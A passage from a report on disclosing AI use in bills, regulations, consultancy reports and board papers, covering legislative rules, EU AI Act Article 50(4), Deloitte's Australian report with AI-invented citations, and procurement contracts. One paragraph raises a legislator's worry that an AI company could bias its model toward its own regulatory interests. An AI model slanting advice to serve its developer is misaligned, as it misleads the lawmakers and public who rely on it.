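Other proposals include software to check references, joint drafting sessions and help for local councils. Most of Brazil's 5,570 municipal councils have no expert staff comparable to the Senate's, so they are the most likely to use a chatbot in place of a lawyer.

The plan's weakness is that it gives sponsors a reason not to declare AI use. Silveira e Silva says a declaration would not send a bill through a different procedure, yet only declared bills would get the extra review. A sponsor in a hurry could avoid that review by not declaring. A chamber could remove this incentive by reviewing a random sample of all bills, declared or not.

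The study also underestimates concealment. It rejects automatic detectors partly because legislators use AI openly, and gives Porto Alegre as an example. But Rosário deliberately kept quiet about using AI until his bill was law, and he might well have ignored a duty to declare it if nobody was likely to check.

A better precedent comes from the state of Santa Catarina. In February 2023 a member of its assembly introduced a bill on publishing stocks of medicines and announced in the chamber that an AI tool had written the first version. Legal staff had already reviewed and changed the draft. Silveira e Silva attributes the difference from Porto Alegre to the disclosure and legal review, but concedes that two cases known partly from news reports can only illustrate the point.

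### What parliaments and governments ask for

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024 that advise parliaments to label documents AI helped to produce. The union can't compel parliaments to follow the guidelines, so the advice binds a legislator only if their own chamber adopts it as a rule.

In the US House, staff may use AI to write a first draft, but not to finalise legislation or for personnel decisions. They also may not put constituents' information into a chatbot or make deepfakes. In theory the penalties include dismissal and prison, but nobody The Washington Post asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined an employee. Most staff said they didn't know the rules, and a former senior Republican employee described his office as "a free-for-all."

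BABL AI's *AI Guardrails Take Shape for the U.S. House of Representatives* lists disclosure "when AI contributes significantly" among the House's general principles, which it describes as a framework for each office's own policy. In the Senate, Elissa Slotkin's office has a fairly strict AI policy. Her staff can't use AI to generate final products such as speeches and must take training, and the office makes unannounced checks. Such a policy may improve the office's work, but it doesn't disclose AI's role in that work to other senators.

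A Senate memo of March 2026 similarly covers the use of chatbots, approving ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* quotes the memo as listing "drafting and editing documents" among Copilot's uses.

About 2,100 European Parliament staff, roughly a fifth of the total, regularly used general chatbots to write amendments, speeches and questions, according to a July 2026 Politico report that Silveira e Silva describes. The parliament is building an internal AI platform, which should keep drafts confidential, but members won't have to declare that they used it. A binding duty to do so would require a change to the parliament's rules of procedure.

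UK government guidance focuses more on disclosing the use of AI systems than on labelling the documents they help write. The 2025 *AI Playbook* tells civil servants to be open about where and how they use AI, and to identify automated replies to the public. Central departments must also publish records of certain algorithmic tools, mainly those that deal directly with the public or strongly influence decisions about it. Readers of a ministerial statement still can't tell whether a chatbot drafted it.

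Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he consulted chatbots for a second opinion, and critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. But Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosures of AI use in Swedish parliamentary motions.

| Source of the rule | What it says about AI text | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-Parliamentary Union | Label documents that AI helped to produce | No, it is advice to parliaments |
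| US House | Don't use AI to finalise legislation | Yes, but with no known enforcement |
| US Senate | Staff may draft with three approved chatbots | It grants permission and sets no known duty to label |
| European Parliament | No duty to declare AI use in amendments | No rule to enforce |
| UK government | Be open about AI use and identify automated replies | Guidance for officials, with compulsory records for some tools |

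### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a binding rule on AI text, with a large exemption. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of its AI Act has required organisations to disclose that text is artificial if they used AI to generate or manipulate it and published it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

AI-generated text doesn't need a label if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A ministry that publishes a chatbot's report on flood risk has to label it unless an official has reviewed the report and the ministry takes editorial responsibility for it.

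This exemption makes sense if the purpose is to ensure that somebody is accountable for what the public reads. But the article doesn't define how thorough a review must be. An official who checks a report's tone but not its footnotes could claim to have reviewed it. ENISA, the EU agency whose reports cited AI-invented sources, could probably have claimed the exemption if the rule had applied then.

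The article is also a poor fit for bills, because a councillor submits a bill to persuade other councillors, and it is doubtful whether that counts as publishing text to inform the public. A press release or an official report on the same policy fits the wording better. Silveira e Silva cites two legal scholars, Rangone and Megale, who point out that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI for courts and elections but not for writing laws.

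### What a US agency has to explain

US agencies write detailed rules under powers Congress gives them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them, and state the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts can strike down arbitrary rules. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice.

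Suppose an agency requires lorry owners to have their brakes inspected every 90 days, and a chatbot suggested the number. The agency has to justify 90 days with evidence, such as crash records. If the evidence supports the number, it hardly matters where the number came from. But an agency without such evidence can also ask the chatbot for a justification, and may get one that looks just as good as a justification based on evidence.

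McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the Trump administration planned to draft federal transport regulations with Google's Gemini. In August 2026, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes the concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

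People can challenge a rule over an agency's use of AI only if they know the agency used it. The law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't acknowledge AI use in specific rules and that AI text can pass undetected. In the abstract of her paper, posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she also accepts that AI and other outside helpers can have a legitimate part in rulemaking. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise, so an agency that says nothing about AI starts with an advantage.

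People challenging a rule don't always need to know that AI helped write it. If the rule depends on a study that doesn't exist, they can object to the lack of evidence whether a person or an AI invented the study. Hiding AI use protects an agency more when readers can't see the fault in the rule itself, for instance if officials adopted a chatbot's reasons without considering them.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) expects that, unless agencies' incentives change, AI will make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. Nick Caputo, the legal scholar whose optimism Broughel criticises, agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI well. A disclosure rule alone wouldn't supply those incentives, because an agency could disclose that it used Gemini and still publish reasons that played no part in its decision.

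The REAL Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks AI bills, listed it in February as introduced but not passed.

### An ordinary tool, or something voters should know

Many legislators see no need to disclose their use of AI. The Economist (2026) quotes one who calls AI "an accepted tool, same as a calculator is to do math". It also cites a National Conference of State Legislatures survey in which 44% of state legislative staff said they had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. The survey covers any use at work, so it doesn't show how many bills AI drafted.

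The strongest practical case for AI comes from legislatures with few resources. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House, has no paid staff. She told McQue that she uses LLMs to summarise bills, compare other states' laws and suggest revisions, and then has another person check the results. One search led her to a California law, which she used as the basis for a bill. Ryan Calo, a law professor, adds that interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them.

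Comparing a chatbot to a calculator works for spelling and summaries that the user checks. The comparison fails when the chatbot picks a deadline or decides who counts as a "state", because the user of a calculator chooses which sum to do. An intern is a closer comparison, but an intern, like a lobbyist, may remember the reasons for a draft.

Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer quoted by McQue, says that nobody can hold an AI to account because it can't explain why it chose its words, and that the public can't question how legislators used it. Representative Norma Torres said in a statement to Politico that members and their staff are responsible for the bills they introduce, and that this responsibility "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot".

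Legislators also have a particular reason to name the AI product they used. AI companies have an interest in how governments regulate AI, and Priestley worries that a company could make its model favour that interest. She has tested this a little by asking LLMs about the dangers of AI, and was surprised that they gave evidence of those dangers, though a few answers can't rule out a subtle bias.

A legislator's colleagues usually have a stronger claim than voters to know how AI was used to draft a bill. They have to decide how closely to check the bill before they vote, and they rely on the sponsor's word for much of it. Voters mostly judge the results, but they also choose representatives for their judgement. A chatbot's role is relevant to that choice if it settled the bill's main trade-offs, but not if it only corrected the grammar.

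### Labelling the text or naming who answers for it

A legislature could require a label on AI-drafted bills, or require a named person to explain why each provision is there, where any figure came from and who checked it. Under the second rule, someone would have had to explain the 30 days in the water-meter ordinance or admit that they couldn't.

| What a member wants to know before the vote | Label saying "drafted with AI" | Named person for each provision |
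|---|---|---|
| Did AI write any of this? | Yes | Only if the person says so |
| Why is the deadline 30 days? | No answer | An answer, or an admission that there isn't one |
| Who checked the figures? | No answer | A name |
| Do other bills from the same model share a bias? | Only if the label names the model | No answer |

Labels take little effort to add, but they become less useful as AI use spreads. Suppose a drafting office has time to check 100 of 1,000 bills thoroughly. If 100 bills carry a label, it can check all of them. If 900 do, it can check only one in nine of those, and the label no longer helps it choose which. Labels can also prejudice readers against sound bills and lead them to give unlabelled bills less scrutiny than they need.

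Naming a person avoids some of these problems. It works equally well for text from a lobbyist, an intern or a chatbot, so nobody has to decide how much AI help counts. It also doesn't depend on detecting AI. Sponsors who don't know that a chatbot wrote their text can't label it as AI-written, but they can still check whether its numbers have sources.

Naming a person takes more work, however. If each explanation takes 15 minutes, a bill with 20 provisions needs five hours of work, and a long budget bill would need far more. Legislatures could limit the duty to provisions that set a number, define who qualifies or create a penalty, because an unnoticed choice does the most harm there.

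It can also become a formality. A minister could put their name to every clause without reading any of them, or ask a chatbot to write the explanations. Members can test for this by questioning the named person in committee and checking a few of the sources. Someone who has only memorised a chatbot's reasons might still pass, but other people can then examine those reasons before the vote.

A named person who can explain a bill helps members judge it more than a label disclosing AI use does, though a label that names the model is more useful for studying many bills. A legislature could publish that person's explanations with each bill and keep a searchable record of the models used, without imposing extra requirements on bills that disclose AI use. If members found that nobody could explain a deadline in a bill, they could ask the department that would have to meet it.

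## Disclosure in companies and in the reports they buy

A company or agency that buys a report can write a duty to disclose AI use into the contract and refuse to pay a supplier who breaks it, which a legislature can't easily do to its members. Australia's government tightened its contracts in this way after the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report with invented references in 2025.

### Deloitte's review of welfare penalties

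In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, whose computer system automatically penalises some people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and official policy, state whether the system was working as intended, and suggest improvements. Newsday (2025) reports a fee of A$440,000.

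The department knew about some of the AI use. In a letter of 2 September 2025, released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said it had proposed using AI to analyse the code and had set out the risks. The department assessed the proposal and agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool that ran on its own systems.

Just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house chatbot, for what the letter calls "publishing related tasks". These were to shorten a summary of a court case about welfare debts and to complete and format the citations. The team gave the AI its full list of sources, but the AI still produced references to works that don't exist.

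The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations checked the footnotes before publication, but mainly for broken links. On 1 July an official emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, which the department later released. Nine were faulty links and three concerned page numbers. Footnote 2 cited a book that didn't exist, but it had no link, so checking for broken links would not have caught it.

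Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the report came out. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors, which is among the letters the department has released. The law scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that she never wrote two books the report credited to her, including one it cited on five pages. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from "Justice Davis", supposedly from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The judge's name is Davies, and the order has no such paragraphs.

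Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. Rudge thought the findings could no longer be trusted, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the newspaper's story. The false citations don't show that Deloitte misread the code, because the code analysis was separate work. But the footnotes were the part readers could check. Few could repeat the code analysis, so they had to trust Deloitte on it.

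### When Deloitte disclosed the other AI use

Deloitte apologised to the employment department in August and described the errors as badly transcribed citations. It then told the Department of Finance, which runs the government's list of approved consultancies, that generative AI had caused them. It also claimed that the employment department already knew the cause.

Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected on 8 September that Deloitte had "at no point" told her department this. She asked the firm to correct its statement and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. Her letter also records that Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte later accepted that it hadn't initially told the department, and in October it agreed to a partial refund.

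The revised report, published on 3 October, disclosed AI use for the first time. In its covering letter, Deloitte said it had added a note about the code-analysis tool, but it mentioned no such note about the citations or the case summary. The disclosure therefore covered the AI use that the client had approved but not the uses that had caused the errors, so a reader could easily have blamed the wrong tool.

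Deloitte's explanation of its checks also changed. In September it said that staff had reviewed the AI's output and missed some mistakes. On 14 October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote in an apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if somebody glanced over the output but didn't do the review the firm required. The department had to replace the report again in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

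### What buyers changed in their contracts

Suitable contract terms existed before Deloitte delivered the report. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) describes a set published that April for technology purchases, but Deloitte had been working under a different arrangement since the previous December. The government's later AI plan extended the idea to consultants, who must now declare any planned AI use when quoting for work, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025*.

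The Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), the order form for consultants, now requires every agency to either forbid AI or approve particular uses. If the agency approves AI, the order must list each system, its purpose, the extent of its use, the government data it will handle and the safeguards. The consultant must check that the output is accurate, keep detailed records and hand them over on request. The consultant is also fully responsible for the work, including any AI use by subcontractors.

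These terms would have helped in the Deloitte case, though they might not have prevented the errors. A team that saw citations as formatting might not have listed them as an AI use, just as Deloitte's team ignored the firm's own policy. But the department could have demanded the records on 22 August and learned the cause before Deloitte explained it to somebody else. The form also doesn't define "quality assurance checks", so a buyer who cares about references should require a person to open every source.

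A refund gives the supplier some reason to do that work. The draft had at least 138 footnotes. If checking one takes five minutes and staff time costs A$300 an hour, checking them all costs about A$3,450. Avoiding a A$97,587 repayment justifies that cost only if skipping the check carries more than a 3.5% risk of having to repay. Deloitte also had its reputation to lose. By December 2025 the finance department was reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

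Strict terms have drawbacks for the buyer too. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (2026), a guide for agencies, warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. The April clauses also ban certain AI systems throughout the supplier's supply chain. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a law firm's guide, explains that this includes the supplier's indirect business relationships, where AI use may be hard to check. An agency that allows AI could save time by approving spell-checkers and similar tools in advance, and asking suppliers to seek separate approval when AI will supply facts, figures or citations.

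Other buyers have made similar changes. AT&T's *Supplier Artificial Intelligence Requirements* lets suppliers use only generative AI tools that AT&T has approved, and makes them responsible for the results. Medicine Hat News (2025) reported that Canada's federal purchasing department now requires suppliers to identify AI use in advance. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates ten days after a news site exposed fake citations in a C$1.6 million Deloitte report on health staffing, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

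The Newfoundland case also shows why a contract should state who is accountable for the work. Canadian Accountant reports that the province's accounting regulator declined to investigate a complaint about the report because the province had hired Deloitte Inc. rather than Deloitte LLP. A buyer can avoid this problem by naming in the contract an individual reviewer who belongs to a professional body and agrees to be accountable to it for the report.

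### A disclosed use of AI and a A$260 million error

Another Deloitte report did disclose its use of AI, but the disclosure did little to help the buyer. Western Australia paid A$166,000 for a study of the costs and benefits of merging three universities. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, Deloitte stated in the report that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. In October 2026, internet users found that the report cited sources that don't exist, as Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) also reports.

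Guardian Australia then found mistakes in the appendix, which gave the total of two costs as A$399 million when they add up to A$659 million. The government said it had been told that the errors didn't change the findings, but it wanted its money back quickly. Nobody has established whether AI caused the wrong totals, but that hardly matters to the buyer, because anyone could have caught them by checking the addition.

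Deloitte's statement was more informative than a bare label because it listed three tasks. It could have prompted the government to look up the sources, but it didn't establish that anyone at Deloitte had done so.

| What the buyer wants | A bare AI label | The Australian federal order form |
|---|---|---|
| The tools and tasks | Only that AI played some part | Named and approved before the work starts |
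| Accurate output | No information | A duty to check, with the method left open |
| A named reviewer | No | Key staff, though none has to be the checker |
| Evidence if something goes wrong | No | Records on request |
| Compensation | No | Full responsibility, up to a liability cap |

A contract can require checks, but that doesn't prove the supplier did them. The Western Australian case doesn't show whether the federal terms work, because a state government bought that report. No published study compares error rates in reports bought with and without such clauses, so support for them rests on reasoning and a few scandals.

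### What directors need to know about a board paper

Company managers usually present proposals to directors in a written paper. Directors need to know which claims the decision depends on, where those claims came from, who checked them, and what alternatives the managers rejected. AI use matters mainly when it affects one of these.

Suppose managers want to spend $20 million on an automated warehouse that they expect to save $4 million a year. The investment would pay for itself in five years, and the board rejects anything that takes longer than six. If the true saving is $3 million, it would take nearly seven years, and the board should say no. The directors therefore need to know if a chatbot supplied the $4 million estimate, and whether the person who runs the existing warehouse believes it. They don't need to know if a chatbot only tidied the proposal's prose.

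There is little official guidance on this kind of disclosure. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, published guidance on AI in audits that covers how auditors should document the tools they use. An earlier guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors deals mainly with overseeing the AI systems a company runs. Directors could follow the auditors' approach and ask managers to record how they produced the most important figures.

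### Business plans judged without a name

Directors can't count on noticing that a plan came from an AI, and the available evidence suggests they may well like it. In *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen*, an early experiment from 2023, Girotra and colleagues asked consumers how likely they were to buy various cheap products for college students, without telling them who had thought of each one. The average likelihood was about 47% for GPT-4's ideas and 40% for ideas from students at an elite university.

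In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) tested ideas closer to business proposals. They ran a contest for ways to reduce waste by reusing materials, and prompted GPT-4 to produce rival entries. Three hundred evaluators each judged a random selection of the 234 entries. They rated the human entries as more novel, but rated the entries produced with AI higher on viability, financial value and overall quality. This reverses the pattern in Si and colleagues' first study, where the AI's research ideas seemed more novel, so neither result supports a general rule about what AI is good at.

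Investors may not differ much from these evaluators. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a competition, and concluded that LLMs could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

All three experiments used models that are now old, and none measured profits. High marks for an untested plan are weak evidence that it will work. Si and colleagues found that scores for the AI's ideas fell once researchers carried them out. No experiments have put AI-written papers before real boards.

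### Employees who don't tell their managers

An executive who presents a paper may not know how their staff produced it. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In it, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

This is better evidence than most software vendors' polls, but it doesn't mean that AI secretly wrote 57% of documents. Someone who once hid that a chatbot wrote an email counts the same as someone who hides AI use every week. KPMG also sells advice on managing AI. Some respondents probably denied hiding their AI use because their employer might punish them for it.

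Schilke and Reimann found that colleagues trust employees less after they disclose AI use, so employees have reason to keep quiet. A manager who asks "did you use AI?" therefore invites a false answer. Asking for the source of a figure, such as a $4 million saving, works better. Employees can answer honestly without admitting to AI use, and if they can't answer, the manager learns that they can't support the figure, which matters more than whether they used AI.

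### Reliance on experts in Delaware law

Company law doesn't require directors to check everything themselves. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors are "fully protected" under section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection also covers reports from "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's professional or expert competence and the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

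The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that the directors should have asked how he had arrived at the price. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), about a large severance payment at Disney, the court listed ways for shareholders to defeat the defence, such as showing that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, or that they missed something so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.

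The section doesn't mention AI, and how it applies to an AI-written report is unsettled. Directors who put their question directly to a chatbot are probably not protected when they rely on its answer, because a chatbot is neither an officer nor a "person" in the ordinary legal sense. A director who reads only a chatbot's summary of an officer's report may also be unprotected.

A consultant's report that an AI wrote is harder to classify. One could argue that the consultant adopts the text by signing it, as a partner adopts a junior colleague's draft, so the directors are still relying on a competent person. The opposing argument is that a company chooses an expert for their judgement, and the board doesn't receive that if the expert never exercised any. The statute's wording favours directors who didn't know that an AI wrote the report, because the test is what they reasonably believed. A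 board that received Deloitte's Australian report without knowing how the firm had prepared the citations would have had a strong defence, but the defence would be much weaker if the board knew that a chatbot had written the analysis and that nobody had checked it.

This could tempt directors not to ask, but deliberately avoiding an answer is hard to reconcile with good faith. Every publicised case of invented references also makes it less reasonable to assume that a well-known firm has checked its work. Australian law is stricter, since section 189 of the Corporations Act presumes that directors' reliance on advice was reasonable only if they also assessed the advice independently. Under either law, the board deciding on the warehouse would be safer if its minutes showed that a director asked where the $4 million came from, and recorded the answer.
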